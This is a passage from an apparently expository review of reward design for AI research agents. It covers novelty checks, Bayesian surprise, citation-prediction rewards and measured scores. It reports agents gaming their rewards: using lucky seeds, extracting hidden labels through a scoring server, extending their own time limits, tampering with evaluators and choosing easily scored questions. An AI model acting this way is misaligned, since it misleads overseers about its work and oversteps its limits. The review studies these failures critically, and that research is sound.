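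Both steps can fail. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, including ten papers that the makers of the first AI Scientist had showcased. Experts in earlier studies had rated novelty without suspecting copying, but Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to presume it. In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found that the method either matched one or two earlier papers step by step or combined large parts of two or three, and the researchers who wrote those papers agreed. The share was 36% when cases in which those researchers could not be reached were included. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases.

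One proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty introduced a "resonance graph". A published paper had already used the same object under its ordinary name, a weighted adjacency matrix, and the other steps of the method also matched. The proposal had passed the literature check run by the system that generated it.

Telling experts to expect copying may have made them too suspicious. The researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more on a five-point scale. The experts also examined only AI-written documents, so the study doesn't show whether human proposals would have done better.

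Gupta and Pruthi then tested the detectors on 480 published papers that GPT-4o had rewritten as disguised proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies when shown the source alongside, but 69% and 51% when they first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, were each given 36 copies and caught none. So a clean result from a plagiarism detector is weak evidence of originality. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a shared archive for papers by AI agents, reports clean results from three plagiarism detectors for the abstracts of its best papers.

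If a reward is based on low similarity to earlier papers, an agent can earn it much more easily with new vocabulary than with a new idea. Old ideas in new words can be selected even without any training, because a filter that removes recognisable copies leaves the disguised ones.

A stricter check creates the opposite problem. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited seven existing checks. They turned each of 95 recent machine learning papers into four disguised proposals, with changes ranging from a different voice to a complete restructuring. Each check could search a set of papers that included the original and up to 19 others, so a good check should reject all 380 proposals. They then removed the originals and ran the checks again, and now a good check should pass the proposals. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that matched nothing in the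 available literature but that human researchers later published, at least in part.

The table shows four of the existing checks and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built. Two of the four come from versions of The AI Scientist. The other two come from CoI-Agent, a system that develops ideas from chains of related papers, and from the idea generator that produced most of Gupta and Pruthi's documents.

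| Check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Still rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea generator | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The idea generator's check caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Gupta and Pruthi report that the same method had removed only about 1% of proposals. The two studies used different judge models and collections of papers, and those choices evidently affect the result more than the written procedure does.

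ClaimNov checks individual claims. One model extracts up to four claims from a proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. The system retrieves the most similar claims of the same type from earlier papers, and the model grades from 1 to 5 how fully each covers the new one. A stronger model then uses all the grades to decide whether to reject the proposal. Judging the proposal as a whole is important because most good research reuses known parts. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected any proposal with a central claim that seemed already covered, they caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas.

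Liu and colleagues suggest using a check like ClaimNov as a training reward. Training would test the check harder than their experiment did, because one model wrote all their disguises in advance, whereas an agent in training could keep rewording until a disguise worked. They also made the original easy to find, so they hardly tested the search step, where Gupta and Pruthi found most of the failures. If someone later publishes an idea, that suggests it was worth pursuing, but not that it was correct.

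### Novelty that fades when someone does the work

Human experts also misjudge the novelty of proposals. In an earlier study, they rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of those ideas. Each researcher received a random idea without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI system. They spent about 103 hours on it on average and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

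| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about one point, a statistically significantly larger drop than for the human ideas, whose scores barely changed. After execution, the AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects that gap could easily be due to chance.

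The fall in effectiveness is easy to understand, because reviewers could now see results. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the researchers could change datasets and other experimental details but not the method, and running an experiment can't make an idea more similar to earlier work. Perhaps the finished paper made a familiar method easier to recognise, or perhaps weak results made the idea look like less of a contribution. Either way, the experts' first novelty scores were partly forecasts, and those forecasts were too high for AI ideas. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the drop may be different for current agents.

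Replacing the experts with model judges may not help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

### New to a database: the A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, the robotic laboratory mentioned earlier, shows how much a measure of novelty depends on the list of known things. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in November 2023, reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The lab had selected targets that were in the Materials Project, a database that includes computer-predicted materials, but not in the main database of known crystal structures.

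In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products and concluded that none was new. In their view, the laboratory's software had misidentified most of them, and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

The main difficulty was disorder, where two metals are mixed at random over the same positions in a crystal instead of each occupying its own. The Materials Project has no entries for this kind of disorder, so if chemists know only the disordered form of a material, a predicted ordered form looks like a new compound. The laboratory identified its products by how their powder scattered X-rays, which may not distinguish the ordered form from the disordered one if the two metals scatter X-rays alike. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably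 known materials in disordered form. They recommend first asking whether known materials could explain the measurements, instead of only checking that the measurements fit the new one.

The laboratory's makers have since corrected the paper and removed "novel" from its title. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. The team stood by 36 of 40 reported successes, called the other four inconclusive and dropped a 41st compound, which had been included in the training data by mistake. They still maintain that A-Lab made most of its targets, which Leeman and colleagues dispute, but they no longer claim that the materials were new to science. A reward based on the database would have credited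 all 41 compounds in 2023.

### Surprise: how AutoDiscovery works

AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, scores novelty without consulting the literature. It receives a dataset but no research question, then proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them and looks for surprising results. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) bases the system's reward on Bayesian surprise, which here is the distance between a language model's beliefs before and after it is shown a result.

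The system first samples the model's belief by prompting it *n* times to judge whether a hypothesis is true. The answers can vary because language models generate text partly at random. Let *k* be the number of yes answers.

It then turns the answers into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of yes and no answers, and its mean is the share that are yes. AutoDiscovery starts with one of each, so the belief before the experiment is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).

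Next, the agent runs the experiment. The system shows the model the results, asks the same question *n* more times and adds the new answers to the old counts. If *m* of the new answers are yes, the updated belief is Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *m*).

The distance between the two beliefs is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the second distribution moves away from the first. The system counts a result as surprising only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer favors its original answer. The table shows the calculation for ten samples before and ten after.

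| Yes before | Yes after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence | Surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.28 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.26 | Yes |

In the first row, the belief goes from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(13, 9), and the mean rises from 3/12 to 13/22. In the second, it goes to Beta(10, 12), and the mean rises only to 10/22. The model's answers in the second row went from mostly no to mostly yes, but the earlier answers still count and keep the mean below one half. In general, a hypothesis that starts below one half counts as surprising exactly when the yes answers from both rounds add up to at least *n*. So the third row counts as surprising even though its shift is much smaller than the one in the second row, which doesn't count.

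This rule can also count noise as surprise. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering yes both before and after an experiment that taught it nothing. With ten samples in each round, the result would count as surprising about 39% of the time, and with very many samples the rate would fall only to 25%. Real models may answer more consistently, which would reduce the problem.

The last component is Monte Carlo tree search, which decides what to test next. Each node in the tree is a hypothesis, and the branches below it are follow-up hypotheses. The system repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

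share of surprising results in the branch + *C* × √(2 ln *N*ₚ / *N*),

where *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *N*ₚ is the number of visits to its parent and *C* is a constant. The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the system has rarely tried. The agent then proposes a new hypothesis based on the earlier results in that branch and tests it. The system updates the counts for every node above it and starts again.

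### What the surprise reward finds

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It found 5 to 29% more surprising results than other search methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. These results show that the tree search works well as a search, but they are little evidence of discovery, because the model's surprise was both the reward and the final score.

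Agarwal and colleagues asked annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering to judge results from four of the datasets. AutoDiscovery measures surprise by the change in the model's answers, and the annotators agreed that 67% of the results it counted as surprising were surprising. The figure was 11% when the search was guided by asking the model whether a result surprised it. The annotators' ratings for interest and usefulness were almost the same whichever reward had guided the search.

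None of this tests whether the surprising results are true. The model forms its belief after the experiment by reading the output of its own code. When the neutrinos seemed to outrun light, most physicists suspected the equipment and changed their minds very little. But if a bug swapped the labels for smokers and non-smokers, the output might show that smokers live longer, and a model that trusted the output could answer yes ten times and receive the full reward.

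The annotators judged about 98% of 175 sampled experiments to be valid and about 98% to be correctly coded, though all came from one dataset. Even a 2% rate of faults can matter when genuine surprises are rare. Suppose that every faulty experiment gives a surprising result. Faults would then cause about 5% of all surprises if 40% of sound experiments also gave surprising results, but about a third if only 4% did.

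A more basic problem is that rewarding surprise steers the agent towards the positive results most likely to be due to chance, because it favours hypotheses that the model considers unlikely. If the model's beliefs are well calibrated and its tests have the conventional 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, 94% of positive results are correct for hypotheses it considers 50% likely, but only 46% are correct for those it considers 5% likely.

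The same thing happens when a test fails to support a claim that the model rated as likely. If the model gave the claim a 95% probability and that figure was justified, the effect would be real in about 80% of such failures, and the test would have missed it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model's ratings shifted from supported to unsupported more often than the reverse.

These errors don't show up under AutoDiscovery's definitions, because it formally measures belief about whether the given dataset supports the hypothesis, and a chance pattern in the data does support it. A score could instead reward surprise only for claims that prove right, but someone would have to check them.

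A finding can also surprise the model without adding to human knowledge. Five of the 21 datasets came from DiscoveryBench, a collection of research tasks taken from published papers. If the model has not learned a published result, or rates it as unlikely, rediscovering it earns the same reward as a new discovery.

The original AutoDiscovery system can reward close variants of an earlier discovery because it asks for the model's initial belief without showing it previous results. In a follow-up study, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking. This reduced the number of surprises by about 37%. Neuroscience experts independently judged that 13 of 44 surprising results largely followed from earlier ones, and social science experts judged the same of 8 of 32.

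Correcting the reward alone led the search to explore different hypotheses but produced nearly the same number of real surprises. That number rose by about 31% only after the team also had the system remove hypotheses that earlier results already made predictable and favour those least like anything it had tested.

The follow-up also changed the threshold so that a result now counts if the model's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by at least 0.3. This rule is more sensible because it counts a change from 2 yes answers to 7 but not from 4 to 6, though the model still judges its own results.

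### Predicted citations

A paper's influence takes years to show, so some designers train a model to predict it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, do this with a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. In each pair, one paper had clearly more citations than the other, and both came from the same field and period so that older papers and heavily cited fields had no advantage.

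They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and pick the one with more citations. The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6%. Scientific Judge was also right 83.1% of the time on papers from 2025, after the training period, so it had not just memorised famous papers.

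Scientific Judge then provides the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes several ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Because the reward is relative, eight poor ideas earn the same total as eight excellent ones.

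Tong and colleagues report that the trained model's ideas were judged to have more potential impact than those of the models it started from. These judgments are predictions of influence, since nobody can cite an idea before someone has worked on it. It also isn't clear that the judge assesses merit. In one of their examples, it correctly chose a paper about an optimization algorithm over one about generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a reasonable basis for forecasting citations, but the same reasoning would apply if the algorithm did not work.

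Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) raise a similar objection in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They argue that a judge comparing papers with different aims can rely on popular topics or the wording of the results. They extracted the research goal and central idea from about 100,000 computer science papers, left out the results and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year. Their reward model predicted the exact class 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Its prediction was within one class 91% of the time.

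They then trained an idea generator with this reward, using a separate set of papers to make reward hacking harder. In comparisons with real papers that had the same goal, the share of its ideas judged impactful rose from 31% to 52%. Leaving out the results removes one source of bias, but it also means an idea gets the same score whether or not it later works.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied citation rewards to peer review in *ReviewGuard*, training a model to give papers review scores that match their later citations. The target score is one fifth of a paper's citation count, capped at 10, and the model gets a bonus for giving high scores to papers with more than 150 citations. On 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the papers' citations was 0.61. The researchers treat citations as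 "a noisy attention proxy, not as rigor or novelty".

### Do citations track truth?

Rewarding citations could push agents toward false findings, since the best-known evidence suggests that these attract more citations than true ones. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared the citations of papers whose findings had and had not held up in 80 replication studies. According to Times Higher Education, the papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year on average. Among papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year, though this compares only eight failures with 13 successes. The papers that failed were still cited more after the failures became public.

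A gap of 16 citations a year is large by the standards of these rewards. Under Kale and colleagues' thresholds, a paper with 4 citations a year is in the second-lowest class and one with 20 is in the second-highest. The papers they classified are from computer science and the replication studies are from other fields, so the thresholds may not apply there.

Carol Ting, in a comment quoted in the blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), objects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy seem to count a finding as a false positive whenever its replication lacks a significant result. As with the replication projects discussed earlier, some of those findings may be true. This weakens the claim that false findings attract more citations, but it isn't evidence that true findings attract more. A plausible explanation for the citation gap is that surprising findings draw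 attention and are also less likely to replicate.

Citations also reflect who wrote a paper and where it appeared. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, cite earlier research which found that citation measures capture visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. They test research judgement without citations. A model sees a project's goal and results, then chooses between the next step the project's authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models saw 80 such pairs in both orders, and each chose the authors' step both times for between 45% and 67.5% of the pairs. Random choice would do so for 25%. But the authors' step is not necessarily the better one, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as a correct answer.

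Important work can also go unnoticed for a long time. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but few scientists paid attention until 1900. The datasets behind the citation rewards cover much shorter periods. Kale and colleagues used papers from 2010 onwards and counted their citations in March 2026, so no paper had more than about 16 years to be recognised. Rasool and colleagues used conference submissions from 2018 onwards and counted citations in December 2025. A paper ignored for as long as Mendel's would be in the lowest class in the first dataset and have a target score near zero in the second.

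## Rewards from measured scores, and how agents exploit them

A measured score is a number that comes from running an agent's work, such as a trained model's accuracy on test questions, a program's running time, or the share of a performance gap that a method closes. It requires no forecast of citations and no opinion from a human or model reviewer. If a new program sorts a million records in two seconds and the old one took four, the new one is faster on those records and that machine, and anyone with the code can confirm it.

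Even if the two-second time is accurate, the designer may not have received a new and better way of sorting. The records may have been nearly in order already, in which case the program would lose its advantage on other records. The method may be decades old. The program may even have saved the sorted list from an earlier run and printed it.

### Training on executed ideas

Experts' scores for AI-generated ideas fell after researchers carried the ideas out, so an obvious remedy is to carry out every idea and reward the result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for two machine learning problems. The first was to improve a method for teaching a small language model to solve maths problems. An idea's score was the highest accuracy the model reached on validation questions within a fixed training time, and the existing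 method reached 48%. The second was to train a small language model faster. The score was one divided by the model's validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, after 25 minutes of training.

A language model called the ideator wrote each idea in ordinary English. Another model turned the idea into changes to existing code, and the system ran the code and returned the score. An idea scored zero if its code failed. The team used these scores as rewards to train the ideator, which generated 256 ideas per round for the maths problem and 128 for the speed problem.

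The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the maths problem after 40 rounds, and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the speed problem after 68. But the best score in each round went up and down without a clear upward trend. The final averages were still below the existing methods' scores of 0.48 on the maths problem and about 0.31 on the speed problem.

The averages include zeros for failed code, so the ideator could raise the averages just by proposing more ideas that ran. If every working idea had only matched the existing method, an increase in the share of working ideas from 53% to 71% would explain the whole gain on the maths problem. Changes in the ideas during training are consistent with this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, and the ideator's reasoning became shorter. On the speed problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas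 in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end: replacing one standard component with another, and averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

To see why the reward favours such ideas, suppose a safe idea always runs and reaches 49% accuracy, while a bold idea runs only half the time but then reaches 60%. The safe idea earns 0.49 on average and the bold one 0.30, so training makes the safe idea more common. Yet anyone who tried the bold idea ten times would almost certainly see the 60%. This kind of training improves the average result, whereas discovery depends on the best one. Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the ideator its earlier ideas, rewarding length and penalising similarity, but stopped when they saw no clear early gains.

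They had more success with evolutionary search, which does not change the model's weights. They showed a model its earlier ideas and scores, then asked for variants of the successful ones and for entirely new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search found a method that reached 69.4% on the maths problem, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the speed problem, it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on other data or larger models. A high score also does not show that an idea is new, and several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months.

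*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared search systems on five tasks and found that searches generally narrowed too, with solutions becoming more alike as a search went on. Forcing the systems to keep more varied solutions did not reliably improve the best score. The most successful searches also narrowed, but around solutions that were good from early on. Spending part of the budget on independent attempts, and refining only the best of them, raised the scores of three established systems by 2 to 21%. Narrowing therefore seems to do most harm when it happens before the search has found anything good.

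### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of AI agents had far outscored human researchers on a problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model well when only a weaker model can label the training examples. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study of the agents, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details.

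The score is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here, *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a student at 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. The researchers withheld the correct labels, but the agents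 could send predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, and the run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. When the team left these out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. But they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had.

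The comparison with the human result favors the agents. They had far more working time, and because they could submit as often as they liked, they could choose methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use for tuning.

Performance on other problems is better evidence that the agents had found general methods. The team applied two of the agents' best methods to maths and coding tasks, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker there.

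The team also tried one method on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore not have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely, and one trial isn't enough to show that the agents' methods fail at scale. So far, the $18,000 has bought a nearly perfect score on two small models but no demonstrated gain on a large one.

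### How the agents got around the task

The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer. On the coding data, agents ran the code against tests, or grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups tended to be correct. Agents also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Some agents used changes in the returned score to work out the hidden labels of the examples they were least sure about. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used these tricks.

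Running code is a good way to find out whether it works. It was an exploit here only because the researchers wanted to know how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. An agent that ignores the teacher doesn't help answer that question, however accurate its labels are. Picking lucky seeds and extracting labels are exploits in a stronger sense, because they make the score overstate how well the method would do on new examples.

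None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers fixed the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

The study's check for generalisation also missed the dataset shortcuts. Each task had a test set with a different kind of example, such as harder coding problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data scored well on these test sets too. The team therefore ran the main search on the chat data, where shortcuts were harder to find. They recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

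### Changing the limits and using the evaluator

Agents that can write code can sometimes change the rules of an experiment or the program that scores it. In 2024 the developers of The AI Scientist gave each of its experiments two hours to run. When one experiment ran out of time, the agent tried to extend the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it made its script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed. The developers describe these attempts in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), and consider them easy to spot and patch. If nobody had noticed the longer limit, it would have been unfair to compare that experiment's idea with others that had only two hours.

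The same collection describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023 in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a high-dimensional grid one can choose with no three on a line. A search that is good at finding unexpected programs will also find some that exploit the evaluator. FunSearch produced programs that tampered with their own inputs, returned kinds of output that the scoring code did not expect, or altered the stored answer that the evaluator compared with theirs.

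In CloudCast, one of the tasks Sakarvadia and colleagues used, a language model writes programs for copying data cheaply between cloud services. The score is 1 / (1 + cost in dollars). The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, or a cost of about $99. Others scored above 0.015, or less than about $66. When the researchers read the code, they found a program that, while running, looked for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to compare possible solutions and submit the best.

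The researchers then discarded every result above 0.015. This was quick, but the filter would also discard a genuine program that cut the cost by more than a third, and it would keep an exploit that scored 0.012. An agent can't earn a reward for a real breakthrough if the designer rejects scores for being too good.

Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach is safer. During early development, models in Si and colleagues' work several times changed an architecture so that it leaked the text it was meant to predict. The team then froze the evaluation settings and tested every model with separate code that revealed one token, or piece of text, at a time. Such barriers can prevent tampering with the evaluator, but they don't stop an agent from exploiting a shortcut in the data.

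### Proving the wrong statement

As the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, a proof checker can't check whether a formal statement is the intended one. Suppose that an agent has to formalise and prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. It writes that for every number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that, if *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime. This looks similar, but the agent can choose any even *p* above 2, which makes the "if... then" claim true because *p* is not prime. The proof takes a few lines, and the checker accepts it because it is valid.

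On hard problems, most of the rewards could come from errors like this. If an agent formalises 10,000 hard conjectures, accidentally makes 1% of them trivial and can prove 0.1% of the rest, it would collect about 100 rewards for trivial statements and 10 for real theorems. Training would then strengthen whatever habits led to the errors. The same base-rate problem applies to other exploits.

Dharna and colleagues include proof checkers among the parts of science that an optimiser can learn to exploit. A rule that rewarded any code the checker accepted would also have rewarded the theorems in OpenAI's October collection whose code did not state the paper's main result, though nothing suggests that the model was exploiting a reward. Experts can largely prevent this problem by writing and checking the statement before the agent starts, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. That is practical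 for a famous conjecture but much harder when an agent proposes thousands of its own theorems.

### Choosing questions that have a score

An agent can also drift towards questions that have a score, without breaking any rule. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports this behaviour in Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave the agents research questions from three recent papers, withheld the answers and counted how many of the original findings the agents rediscovered.

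One question was how recurrent neural networks, which process inputs one after another, represent time when recalling an earlier input. The agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining how it works. Du and Chung point out that memory performance has a clear metric, so the agents could easily see whether they were making progress. On this question, the agents recovered 42% of the original paper's findings, compared with 70% and 76% on the other two. Nobody had promised them a reward for better memory, and an agent rewarded for it would have even less reason to look for an explanation.

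Better memory can still be useful, and Du and Chung consider that work scientifically valuable. They have more doubts about the agents' judgement in general. They asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author rated three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, because the proposals focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

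### A case in which reward hacking fell

Unlike the examples above, one experiment by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that more optimisation brought less exploitation. Their system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code that controls a research agent but doesn't change the agent's underlying language model. It tests each rewritten agent on a set of programming and machine learning tasks and keeps the new version only if it beats the best earlier one. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

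The team then tested the agents on GPU kernels, small programs that do basic calculations on graphics chips. Kernels had played no part in the selection. The agents tried to speed up each kernel in isolation, and the researchers then used the resulting kernels to train whole models and checked how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the original agent hacked its reward in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

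There were only 38 cases. The rate fell from 21 of them to 12, and the final agent beat the human-built one by three. Srikanth and colleagues, who work for the system's developer, Weco AI, could not identify which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a reminder the system added to every code-writing prompt, which said that hidden data would decide the score. The system also added a rule against choosing solutions with a lucky high score, but that rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

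Nobody selected the agents for less reward hacking, but the selection probably discouraged it indirectly. Each agent saw one score while it worked, but the system ranked it by another, computed from data the agent never saw. A trick that raised only the visible score therefore didn't improve the agent's rank. By contrast, the weak-to-strong agents could see the score that ranked them. The result is therefore better evidence for hiding the ranking score than for expecting exploits to disappear on their own.

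*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that, among other models, the more capable ones hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

### Should the score change during an investigation?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, object to a single fixed score even when agents don't exploit it. They argue that the goals of an investigation shift as results come in, so a reward that was right at the start may be wrong later. An agent that keeps optimising the original reward is likely to discard anomalies when it should learn from them.

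Their example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, materials that let ions move through a battery without a liquid. Suppose an agent's reward depends on how closely simulation and experiment agree. If a material does much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the agent might drop it to protect its score. A good researcher would ask what the simulation had left out, perhaps the resistance where crystal grains meet, and use the failure to improve the simulation.

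Bisht and colleagues also recall the chemist Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that accepted theory ruled out for crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, but it led to the discovery of quasicrystals and, 29 years later, a Nobel Prize. If Shechtman had been rewarded for agreeing with accepted theory, his best strategy would have been to discard the measurement.

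Part of this objection is about badly chosen scores. If the battery agent were rewarded for predicting the conductivity of untested materials, the odd material would become valuable, because explaining it would improve later predictions. But a better fixed score doesn't help when researchers discover that they had the wrong goal. They might learn halfway through that conductivity is already good enough and that the batteries fail because the material reacts with the electrode. An agent with a fixed reward for conductivity would keep improving it, even though further gains no longer mattered.

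Bisht and colleagues propose giving an agent a lasting record of its hypotheses and how strongly it believes each one. The agent would update these beliefs based on experiments, add new hypotheses when it found anomalies, and choose the experiment it expected to learn most from. This could make the agent more flexible, but if it were rewarded for changes in belief, it could also be rewarded for changes caused by bugs in the code, as with Bayesian surprise.

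But a changing score is easier to manipulate. An agent that misses its conductivity target but finds a very stable material could argue that stability mattered more all along. That might be a real insight or an excuse, and the material would score well on the new measure either way. Du and Chung warn that agents without an objective standard may pursue easier questions and justify them as important. An agent that can pick its criterion after measuring 20 properties has much the same freedom as one that can pick among 20 analyses.

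Letting someone else approve the change allows some flexibility. In Station, agents submit a research proposal to a Supervisor, another AI agent that can't run experiments or publish papers. They must then pursue the proposal for a set period, and the Supervisor lets them switch earlier only in exceptional cases. The agents also pause regularly to reconsider whether their work matters. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, the share of findings the agents recovered on one task fell from 76% to 58%.

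A designer could apply the same rule to a reward, although that experiment tested whether agents stick with a question, not whether they can safely change a score. The agent could propose a new measure at any time, but someone else would decide whether to adopt it, and it would count only for later experiments. The battery agent could then switch from conductivity to stability, but the material it had already found would earn nothing until it passed a new stability test.

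## Selective analysis: searching many analyses and reporting one

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new drug shortens hospital stays. It can include patients over 90 or leave them out, adjust for age or not, and compare average stays or median ones. These three choices allow eight defensible analyses. If the agent runs all eight and reports only the one that gives a p-value of 0.03, this is selective analysis, which means trying several defensible analyses and reporting the one with the preferred result. When the preferred result is statistical significance, researchers call this p-hacking.

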